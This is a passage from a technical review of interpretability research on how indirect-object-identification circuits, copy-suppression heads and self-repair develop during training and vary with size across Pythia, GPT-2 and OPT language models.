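The head's contribution also depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Removing the head from the finished model reduces the same gap by 59% in Pythia-160M, 46% in Pythia-410M and 42% in Pythia-1B. If each component added a fixed amount regardless of the others, these percentages would match those from inserting the head into the early model. Instead, the head matters more in the finished model than in the early one in Pythia-160M, and less in Pythia-410M.

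The transplant also does not show what ended the wrong answers, because it uses weights from step 143,000. Accuracy was already recovering around step 3,000, when L8H9's direct contribution was a fifth of its final size. Transplanting the weights from step 3,000 would more closely test the head's role in the recovery.

Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the early head was already doing the same job, but too weakly. When they multiplied L8H9's output at the low point by up to 16, the logit difference rose only from −0.75 to −0.54, and accuracy from 31.7% to 36.3%. They conclude that the early head is not a smaller version of the finished one. This test doesn't establish that by itself, because the finished head's direct contribution is about 180 times the early one's. Multiplying the early contribution by 16 would bring it to about −0.54, less than a tenth of its final value. The attention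 figures are better evidence, because L8H9 attends to the repeated name even less at step 2,000 than it did at step 512.

### Other runs, sizes and model families

Dahiya and Blondin found the same temporary preference for the repeated name in nine more runs of Pythia-160M from the public PolyPythia collection. Three runs differed in random seed, three in the order of the training data, and three in starting weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, to between 14.7% and 36.3%. Replacing the second "John" in the text with another name improved the logit difference every time, by 1.08 on average.

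The runs with a different data order make it unlikely that one unusual stretch of text caused the drop in the released models. The nine runs confirm the wrong preference and the role of repetition, but they don't test the explanation based on copying and suppressing heads, because Dahiya and Blondin did not trace those heads in them.

All eight Pythia sizes prefer the repeated name for part of training, including Pythia-12B, which scores 42.0% at step 2,000. Replacing the signal at the second mention raises Pythia-12B's logit difference by 0.43 at that step and lowers it by 3.96 at the end of training. In Pythia-6.9B the figures are 0.84 and 4.12.

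For a second model family, Dahiya and Blondin used two models with GPT-2 Small's design that Stanford researchers had trained from scratch, saving checkpoints along the way. At step 1,500, the models' logit differences were −1.48 and −1.74. Replacing the output of the first MLP with its output on a prompt without the repetition raised them by 1.12 and 1.47. Replacing the head that would matter most at the end of training, a different head in each model, changed them by only about −0.002. At the end of training, replacing that head lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in the first model and 1.51 in the second.

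The order of events therefore looks the same as in Pythia, but it is less clear that the late-developing heads in these two models suppress anything. Dahiya and Blondin identify these heads by the effect of replacing them, and do not report their attention or direct contribution. Replacing a name-mover head that raised Mary's logit would also lower the logit difference.

The third family is OLMo, represented by OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. After 4 billion tokens, it has an accuracy of 43.7% and a logit difference of −0.22. Replacing the signal at the second mention raises the logit difference by 0.045, about a fifth of the deficit. At the end of training, the same replacement lowers it by 5.14. The reversal is clear, but the early effect is small and was measured at a single early checkpoint, which may not be OLMo's lowest point. Dahiya and Blondin also did not examine individual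 heads.

### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why the models learn harmful copying before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once copying has made the repeated name a strong candidate, or the order may depend on how often each helps predict the training text. They say that distinguishing these explanations would require changing the data, or interfering with copying during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

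The first possibility resembles McDougall and colleagues' guess that copy suppression corrects crude copying learned earlier. In Pythia, suppression on IOI develops after copying, as it would have to if the guess were right. But the order alone doesn't show that copying led to suppression, since many other things also develop after copying.

Three small training experiments provide evidence on the role of the training data. In the first, Dahiya and Blondin trained eight-layer models on Wikipedia text and replaced 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% of the passages with IOI-style sentences. They tested the models on names that did not appear in these sentences.

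| Share of IOI-style passages | Lowest accuracy during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | stays below chance | 28.3% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% |
| 30% | no drop below the starting value | 75.7% |

When the training text contained no examples of the task, the model never learned to prefer the correct name. With a moderate number of examples, it got worse and then recovered. With many, it learned the task without a visible period of wrong answers, though a brief one could have occurred before the first test.

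The second experiment used sequences of three symbols. The right answer was usually the last symbol, but it was the middle one when the first and last were the same. All ten models did worse than chance on these exceptions at some point. This was nearly inevitable, because repeating the last symbol was right on 90% to 98% of the training examples and always wrong on the rest. The experiment shows that a common copying rule with a rare exception is enough to produce the drop, but it doesn't show whether the Pile has that structure.

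The third is closer to ordinary training. Two small models were trained on web text with no added examples, and both came to favour the repeated name over the correct one, with a logit difference of about −0.26 at their lowest points. Disrupting the signal at the second mention helped at 64 of 65 checkpoints in one model and at all 46 in the other. Neither model later developed a strong preference for the correct name. Training on ordinary text can therefore produce the harmful half of the pattern, which persisted in these models until training stopped.

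### Are these copy-suppression heads?

Dahiya and Blondin show that L8H9 attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues' definition of copy suppression also requires that the head attend to the name because the model is predicting it, which Dahiya and Blondin did not test. A head that attended to any name occurring twice, whether or not the model was predicting it, could give the same figures on IOI. Dahiya and Blondin also report no copy-suppression score and no test of the head on ordinary text, and they call it only a suppressing head.

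The appendices give some evidence on what guides the head's attention. In the finished models, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP's output with its output on a matching prompt without the repetition. L8H9's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68, and the attention of the suppressing heads in the two larger models fell by about half. When they sent the change directly to the suppressing head and kept its other inputs fixed, the attention did not change. Components between the MLP and the head must therefore carry the signal. These could equally be copying heads that raise John's logit and so draw the attention of a copy-suppression head, or heads that detect repeated names and mark their position.

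A copy-suppression head should attend to whatever the model is predicting, but L8H9 gives 93% of its attention to one mention of John, while the finished Pythia-160M predicts Mary. The order of the layers may explain this. The four name-mover heads that Tigges and colleagues found are in layers 8, 9 and 10, and L8H9 can't receive the output of heads in its own layer or later ones, so its input doesn't include their boost to Mary's logit. Tigges and colleagues explain the helpful suppression in Pythia similarly: both names already have high logits in the input to the suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name that occurs more often. Applying the logit lens to the residual stream entering layer 8 would show how strongly the model is predicting John at that point.

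A general copy-suppression head should also act on tasks other than IOI. Dahiya and Blondin tried a factual task in which the prompt gives the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first capital again. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7% by the end of training. Again, a head that lowered the wrong answer at the end of training had almost no effect during the drop. They describe this head as specific to the task and don't report whether it is the same head as on IOI. If it isn't, L8H9 may act on a narrower range of tasks than the head McDougall and colleagues studied.

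L9H5, the other copy-suppression head in Tigges and colleagues' diagram, hurts performance on IOI, as the original copy-suppression head, L10H7, does in GPT-2 Small. Dahiya and Blondin's search could not have picked L9H5, because they looked for the head whose replacement lowers the logit difference most, and replacing a head that hurts performance should raise the logit difference. Their dates for suppression in Pythia-160M apply to L8H9 and other helpful heads, so L9H5 could have developed earlier or later.

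## How the strength and effect of copy suppression change with model size

Copy suppression takes away less of the correct name's lead on IOI in larger Pythia models. Gupta and colleagues compared standing suppression in six fully trained models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They calculated it for each undamaged model as

standing suppression = −(sum of the copy-suppression heads' direct contributions to the logit difference)

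If two heads contribute −0.8 and −0.3 logits, standing suppression is 1.1 logits. On 1,000 prompts, standing suppression was about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M (25% of the logit difference) and about 0.2 logits in Pythia-12B (5%).

The logit difference hardly depends on model size. It lies between 3.95 and 5.05 in all six models and is almost the same in Pythia-410M (4.31) and Pythia-12B (4.32). Without the direct contributions of the suppression heads, it would be about 5.4 in Pythia-410M and 4.5 in Pythia-12B. The other components therefore produce a larger logit difference in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-12B, and the suppression heads reduce it by more.

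These models differ in training tokens per parameter as well as in size. Each was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 730 per parameter for Pythia-410M but only 25 for Pythia-12B. If standing suppression keeps growing late in training, Pythia-12B may have little of it because it was trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Pythia-410M had reached 25 tokens per parameter by about step 5,000, which is one of the checkpoints that Gupta and colleagues examined, so comparing that checkpoint with the finished Pythia-12B would partly test this explanation.

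### A lead that overshoots

Gupta and colleagues propose an explanation based on how the answer builds up from layer to layer. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream after each layer and averaged the logit difference over prompts. In the four smaller models, which have up to 2.8 billion parameters, the average rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, which they call an overshoot. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, the average is highest at the output.

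On their account, smaller models favour the correct name too strongly and rely on later suppression to correct this, while larger models form the answer in a more specialised way and need less correction. This resembles McDougall and colleagues' guess that copy suppression reduces overconfidence.

The size of the overshoot depends on how one reads the middle layers. Before scoring the tokens, a transformer rescales the residual stream by its overall size, and Gupta and colleagues recalculated this scale at every layer. The lead can therefore shrink even when no component acts against the correct name. For example, if the part of the residual stream that favours Mary over John stays at 50 while the scale grows from 10 to 12, the lead falls from 5.0 to 4.2. When they separated the effect of rescaling from that of copy suppression, they found that copy suppression alone could not account for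 the fall.

The overshoot also disappears when Gupta and colleagues compare the correct name's logit with the average logit of all other tokens instead of the repeated name's logit. By this measure, the correct name's score is highest at the output in all six models. In the later layers of the smaller models, Mary's score therefore keeps rising relative to the average token, and its lead over John must shrink because John's score rises faster. Suppression heads may still be slowing Mary's rise, but something else must be raising John's score.

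To see whether suppression and overshoot develop together, Gupta and colleagues followed both through training in Pythia-410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B. They left out the other two models because they couldn't establish where the intermediate checkpoints had come from. At each checkpoint, they measured the overshoot as

overshoot = highest average logit difference after any layer − average logit difference at the output

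They also re-identified the copy-suppression heads at each checkpoint and summed their standing suppression. The two quantities broadly followed each other. In some periods both grew, in others both levelled off or declined after an earlier rise, and in some cases both stayed weak.

This is only an association, as Gupta and colleagues point out, because they observed the checkpoints without changing anything in training. The two measurements are also linked by definition. If a model's lead reaches 5 logits in layer 15 and a suppression head then lowers it to 4, the overshoot is 1. Without that head, and with nothing else changed, the lead would stay at 5 and the overshoot would be zero. A head that lowers the lead after its peak creates both suppression and overshoot, so the two would tend to grow together even if suppression had formed for a different reason.

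A better test would be to keep the suppression heads switched off during one training run and compare it with a normal run. If suppression forms in response to an excessive lead, the lead in the middle layers should still become excessive without those heads, and the model's final predictions should be overconfident.

### How much suppression the models release after damage

Standing suppression affects how well a model withstands damage, because heads that subtract less after the damage give back part of what the model has lost. To measure this, Gupta and colleagues set the output of some retrieval heads to zero. Their retrieval heads include the name-movers but are a broader group, since a head can also qualify by attending from the second John to the first. They removed the heads with the largest direct contributions first and left the copy-suppression heads alone. They then accounted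 for the result with an identity:

H = D − R − B − N

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D (deficit) | direct contribution that the damaged heads lose |
| R (release) | how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract |
| B (backup response) | change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs |
| N (normalisation) | change due to the final rescaling step |
| H (harm) | fall in the logit difference at the output |

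The identity holds, apart from small rounding errors, because every component belongs to exactly one group. The experiment measures the size of each term.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the point where the deficit reached 0.5 logits, which they estimated from the measurements on either side. Removing the same number of heads from each model would not be a fair comparison, because the top ten heads contribute 1.3 to 3.7 logits depending on the model.

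In Pythia-410M, release leaves about 27% of the deficit, so R is about 0.365. The backup response and normalisation together add about 0.185. The harm is therefore 0.5 − 0.365 − 0.185 = −0.05, so the correct name's lead ends up slightly larger than before the damage. In Pythia-12B, release leaves nearly 90% of the deficit, so R is about 0.05. The backup response and normalisation add about 0.07, and the lead falls by about 0.38.

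The release is about a third of the standing suppression in Pythia-410M (0.365 of 1.1) and about a quarter in Pythia-12B (0.05 of 0.2). This suggests that the suppression heads in the larger model respond nearly as readily but have less suppression to release.

The models in between show no steady trend. Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on 2,000 new prompts, using damage set in advance to produce a deficit of about 0.8 logits. In the table, the backup response is the sum of the attention and MLP responses, which they report separately.

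| Model | Deficit | Release | Backup response | Normalisation | Harm | Deficit left after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 27% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 106% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 100% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 81% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 87% |
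| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 91% |

Only Pythia-410M recovers much of its loss through release. In the other five models, release is small or slightly negative. It is lowest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which are not the largest models. The results for each size come from one training run, so Pythia-410M could be unusual for reasons unrelated to its size.

The harm rises sharply between Pythia-1.4B, which loses nothing overall, and Pythia-2.8B, which loses more than half of the deficit. The reason for this rise is a weaker backup response, which drops from 0.752 to 0.180. Suppression can't explain it, because release is greater in Pythia-2.8B. The finding that larger models recover less is well supported in these data.

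The near-zero release in Pythia-1B is surprising because that model's lead overshoots, so by Gupta and colleagues' account there should be suppression to release. In a further experiment that suggests an explanation, they damaged the retrieval heads again but held selected later heads at their outputs from the undamaged model, so that these heads could not respond.

| Model | Harm, all heads free to respond | Harm, backup heads held | Harm, backup and suppression heads held | Added by holding suppression heads |
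|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 | 0.650 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1.4B | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 | 0.110 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 | 0.454 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 | 0.230 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 | 0.140 |

In Pythia-1B, holding the one selected backup head fixed raises the harm by only 0.10, but also holding the suppression heads fixed raises it by another 0.94. The suppression heads can therefore respond strongly when the backup head doesn't. This is most likely because the backup head normally restores support for the correct name, which leaves the suppression heads with as much to suppress as before.

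The last column better indicates how much suppression each model could release, though it also includes knock-on effects in later components. The two largest models have lower values than the two smallest, which fits the reported decline in standing suppression. Pythia-1.4B is the exception, with the lowest value despite its overshoot. It has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-410M, so the number of heads does not explain the difference between them.

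### GPT-2 XL and OPT

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model at 1.5 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues measured standing suppression of 0.41 logits, or about 9% of the logit difference, which is between the figures for Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B. When they removed the ten strongest retrieval heads, the suppression heads released 0.32 logits, more than three-quarters of what they had been subtracting. Total recovery was 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from the backup response and 0.14 from normalisation. When they removed twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice the release. They measured only one GPT-2 model, so this doesn't show a trend within the family, but it does illustrate that suppression heads can release no more than they were already subtracting.

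The clearest support for a trend comes from OPT, Meta's model family. Gupta and colleagues tested OPT models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters at a deficit of 0.5 logits. The share of the deficit left after release rose with each increase in size. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model it was slightly more than 100%, so the suppression heads subtracted a little more after the damage than before.

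They also damaged the retrieval heads more realistically, by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the deficit that reached the output was 41% in the smallest OPT model and 98% in the largest. In Pythia it rose from 55% at 410 million parameters to 91% at 12 billion, with some variation in between. These percentages combine the effects of release, backup and normalisation, so they support the claim that larger models recover less but do not isolate the role of suppression.

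### Whether two heads are enough

Gupta and colleagues counted two copy-suppression heads in every Pythia model they compared, because their rule always included the two highest-scoring heads and no other head reached the threshold of 0.5. If suppression is spread over more heads in larger models, the top two would capture a smaller share of it, and standing suppression would seem to fall even if the total had not changed.

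The number of retrieval heads grows roughly in proportion to the total number of attention heads. Gupta and colleagues found 98 retrieval heads in Pythia-410M and 389 in Pythia-12B, and in all six models these heads make up between 21% and 28% of the total. If the number of suppression heads grew at the same rate, a model the size of Pythia-12B would have seven or eight for every two in Pythia-410M.

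The weight tests give some evidence against this. Only one head reaches 0.5 in Pythia-410M and only two do in Pythia-12B, which has almost four times as many heads, so strong, general copy-suppression heads are rare at both sizes. But the threshold is strict. Ten heads that each scored 0.4 and lowered the lead by 0.1 would together supply a full logit of standing suppression, and none of them would be counted.

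A suppression head outside the chosen pair still appears in the identity, but its release counts as part of the backup response. Counting more or fewer suppression heads therefore changes the split between release and backup but not the total harm, so the finding that larger models recover less does not depend on that choice.

In Pythia-12B, 34 heads supplied 90% of the positive attention response after damage, compared with one head in Pythia-1B. Preventing these 34 heads from responding added 0.30 logits of harm. Even if all 34 were uncounted suppression heads, adding this harm to the measured release of 0.08 would give about 0.38, well below the 0.58 in Pythia-410M. This limit is rough because the added harm includes effects on later components. For Pythia-2.8B, the same calculation does not rule out a release as large as Pythia-410M's, because preventing the backup heads from responding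 added 0.84 logits.

The backup head in Pythia-1B may be a suppressor. After the damage, the attention heads outside the chosen pair together added 1.11 logits, more than the 0.80 that the model had lost, and one head supplied most of the positive change. A head that only took over copying Mary might not overcompensate so much, but a head that had been subtracting a logit or more and then stopped would produce the same figures. Measuring the head's direct contribution in the undamaged model would distinguish the two cases, since a suppressor's would be strongly negative.

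Gupta and colleagues also applied the rule from their checkpoint analysis in the experiments that held heads at their undamaged output. That rule can include more than two heads, so it partly accounts for suppression being spread across heads. But it excludes any suppressor that fails the weight tests, and the checkpoint analysis does not include Pythia-12B, where spreading matters most. A more direct check would add up the contributions of every head that attends mainly to the correct name and lowers that name's logit, whatever the head's score on the weight tests, and compare the totals across model sizes.

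### Which name the heads lower

Results differ on whether copy suppression helps or hurts performance on IOI. It hurts in GPT-2 Small, whereas Tigges and colleagues report that it helps in Pythia. Gupta and colleagues, also working with Pythia, measured a net harm at the sizes for which they give figures. The research groups used different rules to choose which heads to study, and most of these rules partly determine whether the measured effect is a help or a harm.

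| Study | Models | Rule for choosing heads | Effect on IOI | Does the rule fix the direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | strong negative effect on the logit difference | hurts | yes |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia-160M to 2.8B | copy-suppression score above 10%, and ablation lowers the logit difference | mostly helps | yes, as stated |
| Dahiya and Blondin | Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B | replacement lowers the logit difference most | helps | yes |
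| Gupta and colleagues, finished models | Pythia-410M to 12B | highest scores on the weight tests | hurts on balance | no |
| Gupta and colleagues, checkpoints | Pythia-410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B | weight tests, attention to the correct name, and a negative contribution | hurts | yes |

In their main text, Tigges and colleagues accept only heads whose removal reduces the logit difference. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude every harmful head, including L9H5, but L9H5 appears in their diagram of Pythia-160M. Their copy-suppression score can't explain this discrepancy because it was measured on ordinary web text, not on IOI.

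Gupta and colleagues' measurement on finished models is the only one in the table whose rule doesn't fix the direction of the effect in advance. However, it adds the contributions of two heads, so one could help while the other does greater harm. It also records the contribution to the difference between two logits, which falls whether a head lowers the logit for Mary or raises the logit for John.

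Gupta and colleagues do not name their two heads, but the figures for Pythia-410M make it unlikely that Dahiya and Blondin's suppressing head, L12H12, is one of them. L12H12 lowers John's logit by about 2.1, which increases Mary's lead. For the pair to reduce the lead by 1.1 overall, the other head would have to reduce it by about 3.2. That is possible, and the comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different prompts and their units may not match exactly.

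The chosen heads' response to ablation is stronger evidence. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, the chosen heads' standing suppression fell almost to zero. Heads that lower Mary should weaken like this, since the model no longer predicts Mary so strongly. A head that lowers John, such as L12H12, should change little, so if the set had included it, the total effect would have become clearly helpful.

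Both kinds of head therefore probably exist in the same model. The diagram of Pythia-160M suggests this, since L8H9 helps and L9H5 hurts. A single mechanism could produce both effects. If L8H9 lowers John because it acts before the name-movers have raised Mary, a copy-suppression head that reads the residual stream later would lower Mary instead, because Mary would by then be the leading prediction.

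The position of L9H5 fits this explanation, because it can receive the output of the name-mover L8H2. Gupta and colleagues' suppression heads also seem to read the output of earlier retrieval heads. When they removed that output from only the suppression heads' input, those heads subtracted less. If the explanation is right, their suppression heads in Pythia-410M should generally be in later layers than L12H12, which could be checked with the list of heads.

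Differences between GPT-2 and Pythia are probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because Dahiya and Blondin also found a helpful head in each of the two retrained models with GPT-2 Small's design (L10H10 in one and L10H7 in the other). It is unclear whether these heads lower the prediction of "John".

The decline from 25% to 5% therefore probably applies to heads that lower the correct name's logit, and helpful suppression could change differently with size. Replacing Dahiya and Blondin's suppressing head removes 70% of the logit difference in Pythia-160M, 57% in Pythia-410M and 49% in Pythia-1B, which suggests that helpful suppression also declines. But these percentages cover only the most influential head in each model, so they would also fall if suppression were spread across more heads in larger models. The head's direct contribution to John's logit is weakest in Pythia-410M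 and strongest in Pythia-1B, so it does not decline with size. Dahiya and Blondin did not trace individual suppressing heads in any Pythia model above one billion parameters, and most of Gupta and colleagues' evidence comes from models above that size.

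## Whether the heads that do the work are replaced during training

At least two attention heads in Pythia-160M stop performing a function after the model has learned the task that the function seems to support. Tigges and colleagues plotted the scores of up to five heads for each function throughout training. Towards the end of training, L5H9, the main successor head, stops boosting the next item in a sequence, while L11H0 begins to boost it more strongly. L4H6, a name-mover head, starts to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stops at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The model continues to perform well on the year task and IOI throughout these changes.

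Earlier studies of training followed models for at most 50 million tokens, and in those models heads seemed to keep their function once they had formed. L4H6 copied names for about 26 billion tokens, roughly 500 times as long as those training runs, so the earlier studies were too short to show a head losing its function this late.

### A successor head in the last layer

The timing suggests that L11H0 replaces L5H9, but L11H0 can't do everything that L5H9 could. Heads and MLPs in layers 6 to 11 can all use L5H9's output. L11H0 is in the last layer, and a Pythia MLP doesn't receive the output of heads in its own layer, so L11H0 can only change the logits directly. It can raise the logit for 33 after 32, but it can't supply the start year to an MLP for comparison with possible endings. If L5H9 also did that, another head would have to take over that role. The succession score doesn't capture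 this difference because it measures only what a head would add directly to the logits.

L5H9 also affected IOI. At step 2,000, Dahiya and Blondin found it among the five heads whose direct contributions most favoured the repeated name, and its output weights mapped a name it attended to onto that same name. A head can lose one function and keep another, so L11H0 may have replaced only L5H9's successor function.

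The two changes may be unrelated. The plot in the workshop version shows 14 heads over 300 billion tokens, and among that many curves, one may fall just as another rises by chance. Tigges and colleagues picked out this pair after seeing the curves, and they describe no other pair of successor heads that behaves the same way.

### A name-mover that may not have needed a replacement

Tigges and colleagues do not identify a replacement for L4H6. Of the four name-movers in the finished model, L8H2 and L10H7 were already copying names at step 2,000, long before L4H6 stopped at about step 14,300. They therefore did not form to replace it, although they may have grown stronger afterwards. The other two are L8H10 and L9H4. L9H4 is not among the 14 heads in the plot, so a replacement could be missing from it.

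L4H6's copying may even have hurt the model's performance. The head begins to count as a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens, almost exactly when Pythia-160M is worst at IOI. At that checkpoint, Dahiya and Blondin include L4H6 among the 21 heads that copy the repeated name and make the answers worse. It is also one of the five heads that favour that name most.

L4H6's position in the model supports the same conclusion. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, L6H6, L7H2 and L7H9 steer the name-movers away from John. L4H6 is in an earlier layer, so it can't receive their output. Unless other heads did the steering earlier in training, L4H6 copied whichever name it happened to attend to, and losing that function would have left other heads nothing to make up for.

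There is some evidence against this reading. The 21 copying heads as a group change from harmful to helpful later in training, so L4H6 could have become useful before it stopped. Dahiya and Blondin report the effect only for the group.

L4H6 stays in the circuit. The workshop version's diagram of the finished model lists it as one of three induction heads, which help to detect that John occurs twice. Tigges and colleagues therefore found a head that changes its role, though the change may be smaller than the labels suggest. The induction score measures only where a head attends, and the copy score measures only what it writes. If a head passed both tests at 10 billion tokens and then only its output changed, it would seem to have turned from a name-mover into an induction head.

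The loss may look abrupt partly because of how the copy score is calculated. The score counts a name as copied if its logit is among the five highest that the head would produce. If a head is tested on 100 names, and 20 of them rank first while the other 80 rank fourth or fifth, its score is 1.0. If slightly more training moves those 80 names down to sixth or seventh place, the score drops to 0.2, although the head's output has hardly changed. Plotting the logits over the same checkpoints would show whether L4H6 changed as quickly as its score did.

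### A suppressing head that stays

Tigges and colleagues do not describe copy-suppression heads replacing one another in a similar way. The scores they plot for these heads in Pythia-160M are all far below the 10% threshold, so they would be weak evidence either way. Gupta and colleagues chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint, so their totals for larger Pythia models would not show whether some heads had replaced others.

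The best evidence on a single head is for L8H9, the suppressing head in Pythia-160M. It attends strongly to the repeated name at step 3,000, soon after the model performs worst on IOI, and still does so at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin give no values for this head between steps 5,000 and 143,000, a gap of 289 billion tokens, or 96.5% of training.

The simplest interpretation is that L8H9 kept the function throughout the gap, since it was active at both ends. If heads often lost this function and seldom regained it, a head that was active at step 5,000 would probably not be active at the end. For example, if L8H9 had a 20% chance of permanently losing the function in every 10,000 steps, it would have only about a 4% chance of keeping it through the roughly 14 intervals in the gap. L8H9 might have lost the function and regained it, but the model has 144 heads, and there is no obvious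 reason why the same one would acquire it twice.

This conclusion applies to L8H9, not to suppressing heads in general, because Dahiya and Blondin chose that head from the finished model and traced it back through training. Their method can show that a suppressing head in the finished model was already active early in training, but not how many early suppressing heads later weakened.

In Pythia-410M, the corresponding head is also active at both step 3,000 and the end of training, and this second case has the same limitation. The two measurements for Pythia-1B don't show how long its head had been active. Dahiya and Blondin also followed a group of 14 suppressing heads through the training of the released Pythia-160M. The group becomes helpful after the copying heads have become harmful, but its combined effect would not show whether one head had taken over from another.

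To estimate how often suppressing heads are replaced, researchers would also need to track heads forwards from early in training. They could find the strongest suppressors at step 5,000, measure each at every later checkpoint, and count how many still had most of their effect at the end. The data for this already exist, since Pythia-160M has 138 public checkpoints after that step.

### How much of the circuit changes

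The cases above involve only a few heads. To see how much of a circuit changes, Tigges and colleagues compared the heads and MLPs that their search found at different checkpoints. In larger models, circuits were more similar on average to earlier ones, with fewer sharp drops in similarity. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M were the most volatile. Large changes could still occur late in training, as in the gendered-pronoun circuit.

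Larger models may appear more stable partly because their circuits tend to be larger. If one component replaces another in a 30-component circuit, the old and new circuits share 29 of 31 distinct components, so their similarity is 0.94. In a 200-component circuit, the same replacement gives a similarity of 0.99. A replacement that clearly lowers the similarity in Pythia-160M might therefore barely change it in Pythia-2.8B. No one has published the head-by-head curves for the larger models that would settle whether their heads are more stable.

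Tigges and colleagues do not comment separately on the greater-than curves, so the year circuit presumably follows the general pattern. This is limited evidence about its attention heads, because the lists also include MLPs, and the MLPs in the year circuit may well stay the same. Suppose a year circuit has 8 MLPs and 12 heads, and 6 of the heads are replaced by others. The similarity is 14/26, or 0.54, for the whole circuit and 6/18, or 0.33, for the heads alone. The handover from L5H9 to L11H0 would not change the similarity if both heads were in the circuit before and after.

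A circuit can closely resemble its recent versions and still end up very different from where it started. If a circuit of 50 components replaces one of its original components with a new one at every checkpoint, each version has a similarity of 0.96 to the one before. After 25 checkpoints, half of the original components are gone and the similarity to the starting circuit is only 0.33. The comparison with the final circuit is therefore useful. By that measure, circuits fluctuate more from checkpoint to checkpoint but gradually become more like the one at the end of training.

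Tigges and colleagues interpret the fluctuations as components swapping in and out at every checkpoint. Some of this apparent swapping probably comes from the circuit search itself. Borderline connections can drop in or out of the 80% circuit, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that even repeated searches of one finished model can return different circuits.

A second comparison supports the view that many of the swaps are minor. It covers the connections between components and gives more weight to the important ones. Its curves are smoother, climbing slowly and staying high at the end. Weighting can make a large difference. Suppose two circuits share one connection with a weight of 10, and each has four connections with a weight of 1 that the other lacks. Unweighted, they share 1 of 9 connections, a similarity of 0.11. A common weighted version divides the shared weight by the total weight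 of the nine connections, which gives 10/18, or 0.56. If the weak connections keep changing and the strong ones stay, the unweighted measure will fluctuate much more than the weighted one.

The upward trend is harder to attribute to the search. If the real circuit never changed and the search returned a random version of it at each checkpoint, similarity to the final circuit would stay about the same. But a circuit that gradually approaches its final size will also grow more similar to the final version. Comparing only the strongest 20 components at each checkpoint would remove this effect of size.

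### Different heads in different runs

Two training runs can end with different heads performing the same role even if no head is replaced during either run. In one of the two retrained models with GPT-2 Small's design, L10H10 matters most for preferring the correct name, while in the other, L10H7 does. Dahiya and Blondin take this as a sign that the role is more stable than the component that performs it. That is a reasonable conclusion about separate runs, but it is not evidence that either head took over from another during training.

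A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* points out. Its layer is more meaningful, because the layer determines which other components can provide input to the head. The table gives the layer of each model's most influential head of this kind as a fraction of the distance from the first layer to the last.

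| Model | Head | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 Small design, first run | L10H10 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2 Small design, second run | L10H7 | 0.91 |

The heads in the two GPT-2 runs are in the same layer, which would happen by chance one time in twelve if all layers were equally likely. In the Pythia models, the heads are between about halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. All five heads are in the second half of their models, but five cases are too few to conclude much more.

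Copying heads also differ between runs. Dahiya and Blondin list 21 in the released Pythia-160M and 12 in the retrained one, and only L8H2 and L11H11 are on both lists. Two random selections of those sizes from 144 heads would share 1.75 on average, so a head's label in one run is almost useless for predicting its role in the other. Its layer doesn't help much either, since both lists range from layer 2 to layer 11.

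*Toward a Theory of Generalizability* proposes five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, develop at the same time, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the models' weights. The paper tests timing and position for previous-token heads, using nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes.

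Strong attention to the previous token appeared between about steps 512 and 2,000 in all four sizes, and a single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variation. In larger models it appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The positions of the heads varied considerably more than the timing, between runs and especially between sizes. The paper's choice of measure for attention to the previous token affected the results on position but not those on timing.

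These curves can't show whether one head replaces another within a run. They plot the highest score of any head at each checkpoint, so a curve would stay flat if one head's score fell while another's rose to the same level. They also have few points later in training, since 12 of the 16 checkpoints are in the first 1,000 steps.

The nine PolyPythia runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested on IOI could better separate the causes of variation. Replacing the second "John" at the low point raised the logit difference by an average of 0.94 in the three runs with a different random seed, 1.21 in the three with a different data order, and 1.08 in the three with different starting weights. These differences mean little with only three runs in each group, and the test measured the models' behaviour without examining their heads.

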